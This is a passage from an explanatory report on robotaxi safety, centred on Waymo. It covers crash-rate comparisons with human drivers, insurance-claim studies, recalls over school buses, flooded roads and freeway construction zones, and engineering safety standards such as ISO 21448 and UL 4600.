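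Teoh and his co-authors identified 977 separate incidents in the reports from 2021 to 2024 and read the narratives. They removed those that happened off public roads, weren't crashes or involved a human at the wheel. For the remaining 736, they asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the vehicle had not carried expensive sensors or a well-known company's name. They answered "yes" or "maybe" for 159, and 64 of those involved a driverless Waymo.

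| City | Waymo crashes | Waymo, per million miles | Human drivers, per million miles | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |
| All four | 64 | 1.28 | 4.06 | −68% |

The 95% interval for the last row is a reduction of 60% to 75%. The human total gives a lot of weight to Los Angeles, where Waymo had driven little, but weighting the cities by Waymo's own miles only changes the reduction from 68% to 67%. Austin's figure is nearly uninformative because it comes from two crashes in about half a million miles.

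The puzzling result in San Francisco may be due to inconsistent police reporting, as Streetsblog USA (2026) suggested, and the IIHS data support that explanation. Human drivers around San Francisco had about as many injury crashes per million miles as those in Phoenix (1.27 against 1.33), but only half as many crashes overall. Police records around San Francisco probably miss many minor crashes, which makes human drivers look safer than they are. Waymo's injury-crash rate in San Francisco was 76% lower than that of human drivers, though this is based on only five crashes.

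Waymo's own benchmark for San Francisco is 6.71 injury crashes per million miles, far above the IIHS figure of 1.27. Adding unreported crashes raises the IIHS figure only to about 1.9. Much of the remaining gap presumably comes from the third step, because IIHS used the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo gave extra weight to the busy streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's current rate of 0.67 is 90% below its own benchmark but would be 64% below a benchmark of 1.9. The weighting is sensible, since people crash more in dense districts, but it makes the size of Waymo's advantage in San Francisco depend heavily on a modelling choice.

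IIHS also had to trust Waymo's mileage figures and its accounts of each crash, so its analysis, though independent, is weaker evidence than one based on independently collected data.

### Who was to blame, and in what kind of car

Waymo's crash figures include crashes regardless of fault. A crash in which someone hits a Waymo waiting at a red light counts the same as one in which the Waymo runs the light. Liability insurance claims are a closer measure of responsibility, because an insurer normally pays them only when its own customer is at least partly to blame.

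Di Lillo, Gode and colleagues (2024), in *Comparative safety performance of autonomous- and human drivers*, compared insurance claims against Waymo with claims against human drivers, matched by postcode. The data came from Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, and Waymo took part in the research. Over 3.8 million driverless miles, Waymo had 76% fewer property-damage claims than human drivers would have had over the same distance, and no injury claims, compared with about four expected for human drivers. A follow-up study covering 25.3 million miles found 88% fewer property-damage claims and 92% fewer injury claims.

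The follow-up also compared Waymo's cars with only human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, to account for Waymo's cars being newer than average. Waymo's cars still had 86% fewer property claims and 90% fewer injury claims. Those figures imply that the newer human-driven cars had about 14% fewer property claims and 20% fewer injury claims than human-driven cars in general, so having newer cars explains only a small part of Waymo's reduction.

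A careful driver may help more. In the first study, Waymo's trained staff also drove its cars manually for 14.4 million miles, and their injury claims were 45% below the human benchmark, though the difference was not statistically significant.

Waymo slightly overstates the follow-up's findings when it treats them as robust evidence that it had no responsibility in the vast majority of its collisions. Its cars film every crash from several angles, so the company can defeat a doubtful claim that an ordinary driver's insurer might pay to settle. Some of the reduction in claims may therefore come from this video evidence rather than from safer driving.

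### Tesla, Cruise and other fleets

Nobody can repeat these comparisons for most other companies because, as IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains, companies have to report their crashes but not their miles. IIHS counted 50 police-reportable crashes for Cruise, General Motors' former robotaxi company, and ten for Amazon's Zoox, including crashes of cars with a human supervisor.

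The IIHS study does not include Tesla's robotaxis, because its data end six months before the service opened in June 2025. Tesla has to file the same federal reports, but calculating a crash rate also requires mileage. Ten police-reportable crashes would be a terrible record over 100,000 miles and an excellent one over 100 million. According to Axios' *Waymo robotaxis show lower crash rates* (2026), Waymo is the only major robotaxi operator that voluntarily publishes its driverless mileage. A fair rate would also have to separate trips with a supervisor from trips without one.

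California's records once allowed a direct comparison of two driverless fleets. *Initial Indications of Safety of Driverless Automated Driving Systems* (2024) reports 14.1 crashes per million miles for Waymo in San Francisco and about 60 for Cruise. Uber's human drivers had 15.5, but they didn't have to report every minor crash. Waymo and Cruise did, and they drove in the same city, so the fourfold difference between them is hard to attribute to reporting rules or location. Waymo's good record is therefore poor evidence about the safety of any other company's cars.

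Researchers without mileage data can still compare the types of crashes that cars have. Jang (2026), in *Where ADS Crashes Differ*, used a language model to sort federal crash reports from all operators into the categories used in police data. Crashes while turning across another vehicle's path and crashes with no other road user made up a clearly smaller share of driverless cars' crashes than of human drivers' crashes. In the more serious rear-end crashes, self-driving cars hit another vehicle about once for every eight times they were hit. For human drivers, the two numbers are equal, since every such crash has one car in front and one behind. The ratio was similar without Waymo's crashes, but the remaining sample was too small for a precise estimate.

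The mix of crash types in a fleet's record does not show how often its cars crash. A car that kept braking for shadows would also be hit far more often than it hit others, because drivers would keep running into it. For Waymo, the mileage data count against that explanation. IIHS found that other drivers rear-ended its cars 40% less often per mile than they did human-driven ones, although the uncertainty interval just includes no difference. Nobody outside the companies can check this for the other fleets.

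Jang also found several traps in the federal data:

- Waymo enters "none" as the type of driver in a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. A researcher who selects "none" for 2021 to 2024 gets 455 Waymo incidents and one other.
- Companies tow a car that can't go on driving itself, even if it is barely scratched. In 791 crashes only the self-driving car left on a tow truck, against 159 where the other party's vehicle did, so a tow is a bad sign of severity.
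- The companies write the narratives. In 26 crashes, the recorded damage showed that the self-driving car had done the hitting, but the language model agreed in only seven after reading the company's account.

The last of these also matters for IIHS, because its researchers used the same kind of narrative to judge which car hit which. IIHS wants NHTSA to require mileage from every company and to record injuries on the scale police use. Waymo supports more robust reporting, according to Axios' *Autonomous vehicles' blind spot* (2026).

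### Empty cars and drunk drivers

A robotaxi driving to a pickup has no occupants who could be injured in a crash. Almost half of the driverless Waymos in IIHS's police-reportable crashes were empty. Jang estimated that empty cars explain about 42% of the difference in how often a crash injures someone.

Waymo replies that it counts injuries to anyone in the crash, including pedestrians and people in other vehicles, and that its airbags deploy whether or not the car has passengers. Crashes in which an airbag deployed fell by 82%, the same as crashes with injuries, so empty seats can't account for much of the improvement.

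Another complaint is that average human driving is a low standard. The average includes people who are drunk, exhausted or looking at their phones, and Teoh and colleagues agree that beating it doesn't make a car "safe". Waymo answers that it wants to measure how its cars affect the roads as they are now, and that nobody can calculate a crash rate for sober, attentive drivers because the number of miles they drive is unknown.

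As a rough test of the complaint, suppose that removing bad drivers would halve the number of crashes expected of humans. Waymo's three serious crashes would then compare with 29, a reduction of 90%, and its 183 injury crashes with 512, a reduction of 64%. Waymo would still be well ahead, but its advantage in injury crashes would be much smaller.

### Deaths

Waymo says that it hasn't driven enough miles for a statistically significant result on deaths, and the arithmetic mostly agrees. At the US average, 271 million miles would bring about three deaths. The IIHS data give a closer comparison. Human drivers in the four cities were involved in 4,895 fatal crashes over 222 billion miles, which comes to about six involvements over Waymo's distance. (This count is higher partly because it includes every vehicle in a crash.)

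Waymo counts deaths and serious injuries together, so its three serious crashes may include fatal ones. If none was fatal, a fleet with the same fatal crash rate as human drivers would have had only a 0.3% chance of doing as well. That chance rises to 6% if two were fatal and 15% if all three were. Because one or two crashes could change the result, it is too early to conclude that Waymo's death rate is lower than that of human drivers. A lower rate is likely, though, since serious injuries have dropped sharply and similar collisions cause deaths.

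Waymo also points to a simulation of fatal crashes that human drivers had in Chandler, Arizona. Waymo's software avoided all of the crashes when it replaced the driver who started them, and 82% when it replaced the other driver. But because every crash in the test involved a human failure, the test can't reveal new kinds of fatal crash that only a self-driving car would have.

### What the average leaves out

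A crash rate measures the combined effect of the learned driving, the written limits, the sensors, the maintenance, and the staff who advise a car when it needs help. Nobody can tell from the rate which of these prevented the crashes. Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit and have no drunk drivers, which could account for a large part of the difference between their crash rate and that of human drivers. To find out what one safeguard contributes, a company would have to switch it off and drive millions of miles without it, which no responsible company would do on public roads.

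Dangerous driving that ends without a collision doesn't count either, so a car can pass a stopped school bus or drive into a construction zone without affecting the statistics. Waymo also omits crashes that its car may have helped to cause without being touched, such as when a robotaxi stops in a lane and a van swerves around it into a cyclist. It omits them because police data also leave out vehicles that weren't touched.

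Jang found a hint that awkward stops contribute to crashes. In sideswipes between vehicles heading the same way, the self-driving car was stationary 65% of the time, compared with 6% for human-driven vehicles. The federal categories don't distinguish between cars that had sensibly stopped to let someone pass and cars that had stopped in a bad place.

The results are also specific to the places where Waymo collected them. The hub covers only surface streets, because Waymo has few freeway miles so far, and none of its five cities gets much snow. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), freeways account for 22% of human drivers' police-reported crashes. Waymo adds a city to the comparison once it has enough miles there, which could in principle hide a poor early crash record. Leaving out Atlanta and Mountain View in September 2025 did not do so, because the two cities had only two minor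 crashes between them.

Finally, the hub pools every version of the software. Waymo says splitting the miles by version would leave too few crashes in each group to compare, and recent miles dominate the total anyway. About a fifth of the miles come from April to June 2026 alone. But if a faulty release doubled the rate of injury crashes for a month, the fleet would have about 12 extra injury crashes at more than 4 million miles a week, and the reduction shown on the hub would fall only from 82% to 81%.

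## Investigations and recalls

Investigations and recalls can show why a car failed, and they also cover dangerous driving that doesn't end in a collision. A US company that finds a safety defect in its vehicles has to recall them and describe the defect to NHTSA. For robotaxis, a recall usually means new software or a change to where the cars may drive, rather than a repair in a garage. The company sometimes makes the change weeks before it files the paperwork.

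### Tempe and San Francisco

On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car in Tempe, Arizona, killed Elaine Herzberg, who was pushing a bicycle across the road. NTSB investigators found that the car detected her 5.6 seconds before impact. It was travelling at about 43 mph and was more than 100 metres away, far enough to stop gently. But its software kept changing her classification between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time it did so, it discarded her earlier positions, so it failed to predict that she would cross the car's path.

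The software never classified the woman crossing the road as a pedestrian, because Uber had made no provision for people crossing outside a crosswalk. The software also kept changing its classification of her, which made the problem of the missing rule worse. Uber had also written a rule that made the car wait a second before reacting to an emergency, to avoid braking for false alarms. The last safeguard was the safety driver, who was looking at her phone.

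On 2 October 2023 in San Francisco, a human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car, which braked but hit her too. The car's software wrongly classified the collision as a side impact. It was programmed to pull over out of traffic after a side impact, so the car set off again and dragged her about 20 feet. The software was also programmed to stay put when that was the right response, but it didn't recognise that this condition applied.

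Cruise recalled 950 cars and changed their software so that they would stay in place after such a crash. It estimated that a similar crash could happen once every 10 million to 100 million miles. Even at one every 10 million miles, a million miles of testing would have had only about a 10% chance of including one.

Cruise's first reports to NHTSA left out the dragging, and the company later agreed to pay a $1.5 million penalty. Companies write much of the official record on their own failures, including the recall reports that explain what went wrong. The record also leaves out successes, such as a robotaxi waiting correctly for a school bus. Case reports are therefore poor evidence of how often a car fails, though they are good evidence of how it can fail.

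### Stopping for a school bus, then driving on

American drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing and its stop arm is out, and stay stopped until the bus driver turns the signals off. NHTSA's *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) describes a driverless Waymo that approached a stopped school bus from a side street in Atlanta on 22 September 2025. The car stopped, then steered around the front of the bus, close to children who were getting off, and drove away down the other side, past the stop arm.

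NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October because of a media report about this case. Waymo's cars were driving about two million miles a week by then, and the regulator thought it very likely that there had been similar cases.

Waymo's explanation is in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), the form that the company submitted in December. The failure had four steps:

1. The car stops, or starts to stop, for the school bus.
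2. Its prediction software concludes that the car may be in the way of the bus or of another priority vehicle.
3. A rule tells the car not to impede priority vehicles.
4. The car puts that rule above the duty to stay stopped, and drives on.

The rule about impeding had been in the software for some time without causing trouble, until a release dated 20 August changed how the cars predict what other road users intend to do. Most of the fleet had the release by mid-September.

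A wrong prediction set off this rule conflict. The car wasn't in the bus's way, because a bus that is letting children off isn't trying to move. Waymo changed the software's priorities so that avoiding an obstruction no longer outranks staying stopped for a bus with its signals on. That was sensible, because predictions will sometimes be wrong, and a car with the right priorities will wait anyway.

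Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations for this behaviour. Over about nine weeks and 18 million miles, that is one for every 1.5 million miles. If Waymo had test-driven the new release for 100,000 miles, it would have had roughly a 6% chance of earning even one such ticket. (Cars surely passed some buses without getting a ticket, so the true chance of seeing the fault was higher.)

Scenario tests should have caught the problem, since a stopped school bus is an ordinary sight and the law about it is clear. Waymo doesn't say which tests the release had passed. Perhaps the engineers had changed the prediction method but not the rules about buses, so they had no obvious reason to test those rules again.

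The cars' onboard safeguards also didn't catch the fault. The recall report doesn't mention Waymo's independent check on proposed paths, but if that check was running in autumn 2025, it either didn't include the law on school buses or relied on the same mistaken prediction. Waymo points out that the cars could still detect and avoid people while passing a bus, and that no collisions occurred.

Fleet monitoring worked better, though slowly. On 22 September, about a week after the release had spread through the fleet, Waymo's staff logged a car that slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then kept driving. In October, engineers noticed that such events were becoming more common and traced the cause. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to issue the fix before the next scheduled release, and the new software reached the cars between 5 and 17 November. The full repair took eight weeks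 from the first known event.

### The count in Austin

Austin's school district did its own monitoring with bus cameras that film anyone who passes the stop arm. Hoodline's *Austin Schools Blast Waymo After 19 Robotaxis Blow Past Buses* (2025) reports that these cameras caught Waymo's cars 19 times between 19 August and 14 November. Officials first contacted Waymo in late October.

The district soon concluded that the fix had failed. Quartz's *Waymo has a school bus problem* reports the district's complaint that five of the cases came after a 5 November letter in which Waymo said that updates were in place. But the rollout only began that day and took until 17 November, so the cars involved may still have had the old software. The five cases are therefore weak evidence against the fix, but better evidence that Waymo's letter was premature.

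Later cases are harder to explain away. *Waymo Issues Recall Over Software Allowing For Illegal Maneuvers* (The Truth About Cars) reports that a school official told CBS News Waymo had received its 20th citation by 1 December. *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* (School Transportation News) gives the district's total as 24 by mid-January.

The district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while children were travelling to and from school. On 24 November, the head of NHTSA's defects office emailed Waymo to ask whether it would do so and whether it planned a recall (Topka, *School Bus Follow Up Austin*, 2025). Waymo agreed to the recall but not to the pause. It believed that its software fixes were sufficient (Axios, *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing*, 2025). The district's police chief said that the company "did not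 agree with our risk assessment" (quoted in Koopman, *The Waymo School Bus Problem*).

Waymo publicly defended its cars by saying that they have far fewer crashes that injure pedestrians than human drivers do. That is true of its driving as a whole, but it is a poor defence of how the cars behave around school buses. The law makes drivers wait for a stopped school bus because a child may step out from behind it too late for anyone to brake, whatever their record on other streets.

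### A wrong answer from Michigan

One of the January cases had a quite different cause. The NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account. At about 7:55 a.m. on 12 January, a school bus stopped on a wide undivided street in Austin, with its red lights flashing and two stop arms out. An empty Waymo coming the other way was the first vehicle to stop.

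Three cars then passed the bus in the lane next to it. The Waymo asked remote assistance, the staff who advise driverless cars from elsewhere, "is this a school bus with active signals?" While it waited, a fourth car went by. An agent in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the Waymo drove past the bus, with another car behind it.

The fix of November had nothing to do with this failure. The car had stopped, and it didn't move off to get out of the bus's way. It had the right rule but wasn't sure that the rule applied, and the person it asked gave the wrong answer. That makes it an unrecognised condition, in which both the software and a human failed to recognise the signals. (The four drivers who had already gone past may have made "No" look more plausible.)

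The design also let the car proceed on a single answer from the agent. The car had enough evidence of a school bus to stop and ask, and it could have stayed put until its own sensors showed that the arms had folded away. If the agent was right, waiting would have caused a short delay.

Waymo and the district also collected data together on "various light patterns and conditions", according to a company statement in FOX 7 Austin's *Austin ISD parents concerned after Waymo cars caught illegally passing school buses*. Such data helps a car recognise that a bus is loading, but not decide which of two rules comes first. So Waymo probably suspected by then that it had a recognition problem as well as the rule conflict it had described in the recall.

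Five human drivers broke the law at the same bus that morning, which supports Waymo's view that people set a low standard. But School Transportation News' *Intersection of Autonomous Vehicles and School Buses* compares Waymo's cars with Austin drivers ticketed for passing a school bus. Only about 1% of those drivers do it again, while Waymo's cars had done it 25 times since August. This comparison is too harsh on Waymo. Although the cars share their software and are in a sense one driver, together they meet far more school buses than any one person does. A fair comparison would need the number of school buses the cars met, which Waymo hasn't published.

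### Whether the recall worked

On 6 November 2026, NHTSA replaced its investigation with a recall query of 2,895 cars to examine whether an earlier recall had fixed the defect. According to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), NHTSA said that most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo finished installing the fix. NHTSA will use the query to find out why.

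Bot Mutiny's *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix* (2026) reports, based on the filing, that the total is confidential. The blog also quotes Waymo's reply that its cars have received no citations since March.

Most of the incidents could have happened after the fix even if the weekly number had dropped by nearly three-quarters, because the period after the fix was much longer than the period before it. The faulty release was in wide use for about nine weeks, while roughly 36 weeks of school passed between 17 November 2025 and the start of the query. This calculation assumes that the incidents were spread over all of those weeks.

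Waymo's reply makes the November fix look less effective. If the later incidents stopped in March, they all happened within 12 to 16 weeks of school. For most incidents to fall in that period, the weekly number can't have dropped by more than about 45% after the fix. The count in Austin is consistent with this. It rose by 19 in the twelve weeks to mid-November (1.5 a week) and by five in the next roughly six weeks of school (just under one a week).

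Both estimates are rough. NHTSA's incidents may include some that nobody ticketed, and those could have continued after March. Waymo's fleet was also growing, so incidents per mile fell faster than incidents per week. Most likely, the fix corrected the rule conflict it targeted and cars kept passing buses for other reasons, such as the one in January. If Waymo is right about March, a later change by Waymo helped more than the recall did.

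### Water that the car had seen

On 20 April 2026, an empty Waymo on a road with a 40 mph limit came to an impassable flooded stretch. It identified the water as possibly impassable, slowed down and drove in. The defect described in NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) is that, on faster roads, the car may slow but not stop for a lane that may be too deeply flooded to cross.

The perception system worked, except perhaps in judging the water's depth, which is hard to do from the surface. The car then responded wrongly. The simplest explanation is that the software had no rule to make the car stop for water it might not get through. But Waymo limits the defect to faster roads, where stopping in the lane is itself dangerous. A rule against stopping on such roads may therefore have overridden a rule to stop for water, which would make this a rule conflict. The report doesn't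 establish which explanation is correct.

Road testing was unlikely to reveal the problem with flooded roads. The recall covers every driverless Waymo with software dating back to March 2022, a period in which the fleet drove more than 200 million miles, and the recall report lists only one event. An engineer working from a list of hazards might have identified the problem, because floods are foreseeable. Tesla, for example, excludes them from its operational design domain, the conditions in which its system is designed to drive.

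Waymo narrowed the ODD the same day, using weather controls and map changes to keep cars away from fast roads at times and places with a higher risk of flooding. Four days later, it decided to recall 3,791 cars.

The narrower operational design domain (ODD) was only an interim measure. In its reply to the recall, NHTSA noted that the final remedy was still missing and told Waymo to amend its report. How well an ODD limit works depends on the accuracy of the forecast. It keeps most cars away from most floods, but a car that meets water from a burst main on a dry day will behave as it did before.

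### Freeway lanes closed for construction

The freeway failures are the clearest case of repeated fixes that didn't work. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026) contains Waymo's account of the first failures.

On 11 April 2026, a Waymo in Phoenix drove past signs marking a freeway ramp as closed and into a construction zone. Five more Waymos did the same on 19 April. The road authorities had planned these closures, but the cars didn't recognise the signs. Waymo restricted freeway driving until it had improved how its cars received information about closures and responded to them.

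On 18 May, seven cars in the San Francisco Bay Area entered closed freeway lanes by driving between the cones. Waymo restricted freeway driving again the next day. It blamed the software for giving too much priority to avoiding other hazards on the freeway "and/or failing to recognize the construction zone". The first is a rule conflict and the second is an unrecognised condition, but the "and/or" makes it unclear how many cars had each problem. Waymo left the form's field for the cause of the defect empty, as it did in its reports on school buses and floods.

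On 8 June, Waymo decided to recall 3,871 cars, and its remedy covered both explanations. New software recognised construction zones better, gave them higher priority relative to other hazards, and slowed the car whenever it might be in one. Waymo also improved its tracking of planned closures and let remote assistance do more for a car that had entered a zone by mistake. Cars began to return to the freeways on 25 June, and the whole fleet had the new software by 29 June.

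Between 1 October and 6 November, Waymo's cars were involved in eight more incidents in closed freeway lanes. On 6 November, the company updated its software to "reduce exposure to closed freeway lanes", according to the later recall report quoted in *Waymo Is Having Difficulty Controlling Its Vehicles* (Wilkins, 2026). Three days later, three of its cars drove into lanes that workers had closed with cones.

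Waymo made changes in April, June and early November, and after each one cars again drove into closed lanes. These failures look more like what Koopman describes as ordinary things in new combinations than like a heavy tail of exotic surprises, because roadworks are common and cones are easy to see. A fix for a closure that blocks a ramp with signs may do little for one that leaves a gap between cones.

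Each fix may also have helped a lot. Waymo hasn't published how many closed lanes its cars encountered or how many freeway miles they drove, so eleven incidents in six weeks could be a lower rate per closed lane or per mile than thirteen in April and May. Waymo reported no collisions or injuries in those eleven incidents.

### Many cars, one mistake

The incidents were clustered, with five on one day in April, seven on one day in May and three on 9 November. Clustering is expected when cars share software, but the mileage formulas assume that failures happen independently. Seven incidents in one day are closer to one failure repeated seven times, so engineers learn less from them than they would from seven unrelated incidents.

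Waymo had met this problem before. Its first recall, in February 2024, came after two of its cars hit the same badly towed pickup truck within minutes of each other. (Recalls later in 2024 and in 2025 followed collisions with a utility pole and with gates and chains.)

One advantage of bunching is that staff who notice the first car's mistake within minutes can close that stretch of road to the rest of the fleet. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving a day after the incidents, which was quick compared with a recall but too late to stop the other six cars from repeating the mistake.

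### California closes its freeways

A day after the three cars drove into the coned-off lanes, a Waymo came up behind a rolling roadblock. In a rolling roadblock, a police car with its lights on weaves slowly across all the lanes to hold traffic back, for example while workers clear debris (Hogan, *Waymo Is Recalling Its Robotaxis*). The Waymo tried to overtake. It briefly drove onto the shoulder before the police blocked it, according to Rivers (2026), in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day*.

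This was probably a missing rule. No sign or road marking tells drivers what a weaving police car means, and Hogan had never heard of the practice before he moved to California. He was confused the first time, but he slowed down and stayed behind. Hogan thinks the episode shows that driving is a social activity as well as a matter of following rules. A written rule could still handle it easily, for example "don't pass a police car that is weaving across the road with its lights on". Writing that rule requires knowing about these roadblocks, which are common enough in California that somebody could have written it.

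On 11 November, California's Department of Motor Vehicles barred Waymo from the state's freeways. KQED's *‘Hazard to Public Safety’: California DMV Restricts Waymo Freeway Operations* quotes the department's finding that the cars "pose an imminent hazard to public safety" because they kept entering active work zones. The three entries were on Route 101 near Burlingame. The department also cited the roadblock and noted that all this happened after the corrective measures that followed the May incidents. The ban lasts until Waymo shows that it has solved the problem.

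The department acted on near misses without waiting for a crash. That seems right, because a clean record here is weak evidence of safety. Even if one entry in 50 injured a worker, there would be about an 80% chance of no injuries in eleven entries.

Waymo took its cars off freeways in the rest of the country about a week after the ban. On 19 November it filed a second freeway recall, which covers 4,488 cars, apparently the whole fleet. Claims Journal's *Waymo Recalls Self-Driving Cars Over Closed Freeway Lanes, Manual Traffic Control* (2026) reports that the company was still working on the remedy, and by the end of November it had none. For now, Waymo is addressing the problem by keeping the cars off freeways, which narrows their operational design domain (ODD).

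### When the officer disappears from view

Waymo filed another recall on the same day, also for 4,488 cars. At junctions where a police officer or other emergency worker directed traffic by hand, the cars stopped when told to but could fail to stay stopped. The recall followed a collision in which a car had obeyed an officer's directions, and then something temporarily obstructed the officer, presumably by blocking the car's view.

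The failure resembles the one at school buses, where cars also stopped correctly and then set off too early. In both cases the duty lasts until something ends it. In the temporal logic that Esterle and colleagues used (□ for "always", U for "until"), the rule for an officer could be

□(told-to-stop → (stopped U released))

A simpler version is

□(officer-signalling-stop → stopped)

The two rules agree as long as the car can detect the officer. If a van drives between the car and the officer, the second rule no longer applies and the car may go, while the first keeps it waiting. Waymo hasn't published its own rule, so nobody outside the company can tell whether it has the second rule's flaw. Even the first rule needs good perception, because the car must distinguish an officer who has left from one hidden behind a van. On the available evidence, the car had a rule to obey the officer but failed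 to recognise that the order was still in force.

A test with an officer in plain view would not have revealed the fault. The test also needed a vehicle passing at the right moment. Passing vehicles are common, but testers have to think of combining one with the officer. In this case, monitoring caught the problem only through a collision.

The fix was new software, which Waymo finished installing on 6 November, almost two weeks before it filed the recall. The software may well cover more than the case that prompted it, because a car that keeps an order to stop in memory will keep it there whether a van, a bus or a crowd gets in the way.

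Hogan lists further questions of the same kind, such as what happens if the person waving traffic through a red light isn't a police officer, or if an officer directs the car onto a freeway where it isn't allowed to drive. In the second case, the officer's order would conflict with the ODD. Hogan expects that such cases will have to be "encountered and solved as they come", which is the cycle that Koopman warned against relying on. But he has already identified these two, so engineers can write rules for them before a car encounters either.

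### New software or fewer roads

Waymo responded to these faults by either changing the software or limiting where and when its cars drive. The table shows the number of days from the first known incident. It omits the collision involving the police officer because the date isn't public.

| Failure | First known incident | Days until a limit on driving | Days until new software reached every car |
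|---|---|---|---|
| School buses | 22 September 2025 | No limit | 56 |
| Closed ramps in Phoenix | 11 April 2026 | At least 9 | Not reported |
| Flooded roads | 20 April 2026 | 0 | Still in development at the recall |
| Closed lanes in the Bay Area | 18 May 2026 | 1 | 42 |
| Closed lanes in the autumn | October 2026 | Up to 41, in California | Final remedy still in development |

Limits on driving can take effect within a day, while the two completed software fixes took six and eight weeks. In May, Waymo restricted freeway driving the day after seven cars entered closed lanes. The autumn incidents were the exception. Waymo recorded eight over five weeks in October and early November, tried an update, and kept most of its freeway service running until California stepped in. It may have responded differently partly because eight incidents over five weeks are less alarming than seven in a day.

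A limit on driving works quickly only if the company knows where or when to expect the hazard. Waymo can find every freeway on a map and get a forecast of heavy rain. School buses also run at known times, and Austin asked for a limit during those times. Waymo would have had to suspend service on school mornings and afternoons, when many people want a taxi, but this would have prevented most of the violations that followed, including the one on 12 January. No such limit is available for officers directing traffic, because an officer can step into a junction on any street at any hour.

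## How developers and safety standards argue from test evidence

Waymo approves each software release before it reaches the public, and it approved the one that caused its cars to drive past stopped school buses. To approve a release, a developer has to argue from tests and other evidence that the car will be safe enough. Developers take much of the structure of that argument from voluntary engineering standards, which at first dealt with parts that break.

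### When nothing is broken

ISO 26262, a standard from the International Organization for Standardization (ISO), covers malfunctions such as a dead brake controller or a software bug. *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (Koopman and Widen, 2024) explains that safety under this standard means the "absence of unreasonable risk", where risk combines the probability of an injury with its severity. Engineers list the hazards that a malfunction could cause. They rate each hazard by how badly it could hurt someone, how often the car is in a situation where that could happen, and whether the driver could still control the car. Then they add safeguards until no single hazard poses an unreasonable risk.

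This method assumes a car is safe if it works exactly as its designers intended. But even if its cameras, computer and brakes all work, a self-driving car could hit the lorry with the photograph on its back because its network fails to detect the lorry. The rating for driver control also makes little sense without a driver.

ISO published a second standard, ISO 21448, for harm of this kind in 2022. *Road vehicles — Safety of the intended functionality* (2022) covers two sorts of shortcoming. An insufficiency of specification is a failure by engineers to ask for the right behaviour, including missing rules and rule conflicts. A performance insufficiency is a technical limit, such as a sensor's range or a network's blind spot, and it accounts for most unrecognised conditions. Either can have no effect until the car meets a triggering condition, such as the photograph.

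### Known and unknown, safe and unsafe

ISO 21448 sorts driving scenarios into four areas, according to whether the developer knows about them and whether the car handles them safely. The examples below come from the *Driverless Safety Report 2025* (2025) by Aurora, which develops self-driving lorries.

| | Safe | Unsafe |
|---|---|---|
| Known | A broken-down vehicle on the hard shoulder | An icy road |
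| Unknown | A helicopter landing on the highway | A lorry carrying a windmill blade, if nobody had thought of such loads |

Engineers try to shrink both unsafe areas. They look for unknown dangers through analysis, "guided brainstorming", simulation, and tests on tracks and roads. Once they know about a danger, they change the design or narrow the ODD. Aurora, for example, keeps its lorries off icy roads.

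The ISO standard covers known and unknown scenarios in separate chapters. Engineers test the sensing, planning and actuators in known scenarios, and then the whole car. They also have to estimate the residual risk from unknown scenarios. Later chapters cover the recommendation to release and the monitoring of cars in service.

Nobody can give a current example of an unknown danger, because any danger they can name is already known. Aurora's lorries have since met windmill blades and can deal with them. Aurora hasn't trained its system to detect aircraft but expects its general object tracking to cope with the helicopter, so calling that case "safe" is a prediction.

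The size of the unknown unsafe area is easier to estimate than its contents. A method that goes back to the mathematicians Alan Turing and I. J. Good uses the surprises that test cars have met exactly once. Suppose one kind of unsafe surprise occurs r times per mile on average, and the cars drive m miles. The chance that they never meet it is e^(−rm), so it contributes r·e^(−rm) to the rate of surprises still to come. The chance that they meet it exactly once is rm·e^(−rm), which is m times as large. Adding up all the kinds gives

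remaining surprises per mile ≈ (kinds met exactly once) ÷ m

if engineers successfully fix every kind they have met. In Koopman's example with 100,000 kinds, a billion miles of testing would turn up about 990 kinds exactly once. The formula then predicts one surprise per 1.01 million miles after the fixes, the same answer as before, but without anyone needing to know how many kinds exist.

The estimate covers only surprises that somebody notices, on roads like those in the test. It also depends on how engineers group surprises into kinds. Grouping a hopping kangaroo and a leaping deer as "animals off the ground" gives a lower estimate than listing them separately, but the lower estimate is justified only if one fix handles both.

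### What the newer standards add

UL 4600, an American standard for autonomous vehicles, calls for a safety case, which it defines as a "structured argument, supported by a body of evidence" that a system is safe for a given use in a given environment. It also covers more kinds of loss than ISO 26262 does, including property damage and harm to animals.

UL 4600 strongly recommends adding up the risks from all hazards, which ISO 26262 doesn't explicitly require. The total can be high even when each risk looks negligible. For example, 1,000 hazards that each cause one death per 10 billion miles would together cause ten deaths per 100 million miles, about nine times the US rate.

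Developers also have to keep checking the argument after release, using safety performance indicators. Aurora gives the example of hard braking, where a single hard stop may be good driving but a rising rate suggests that something has changed. Koopman and Widen think UL 4600 handles surprises after release better than ISO 21448 does, though they note that it leaves whoever writes a safety case some freedom to decide what "safe" means.

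A more recent ISO document, ISO/PAS 8800 (2024), covers AI components in road vehicles, including the data that engineers use to train and test them. ISO/TS 5083, *Road vehicles — Safety for automated driving systems*, followed in April 2025 and gives guidance on Level 3 and Level 4 systems from design through testing to the period after deployment.

Its immediate effect is limited, because it exempts systems already on the road or in development when it came out. ISO had also marked it for revision by December 2025. None of these documents settles how a company should decide that its car is ready. Waymo (2025) wrote that the industry had "no consensus" on how to build the case for readiness.

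### A small safety case

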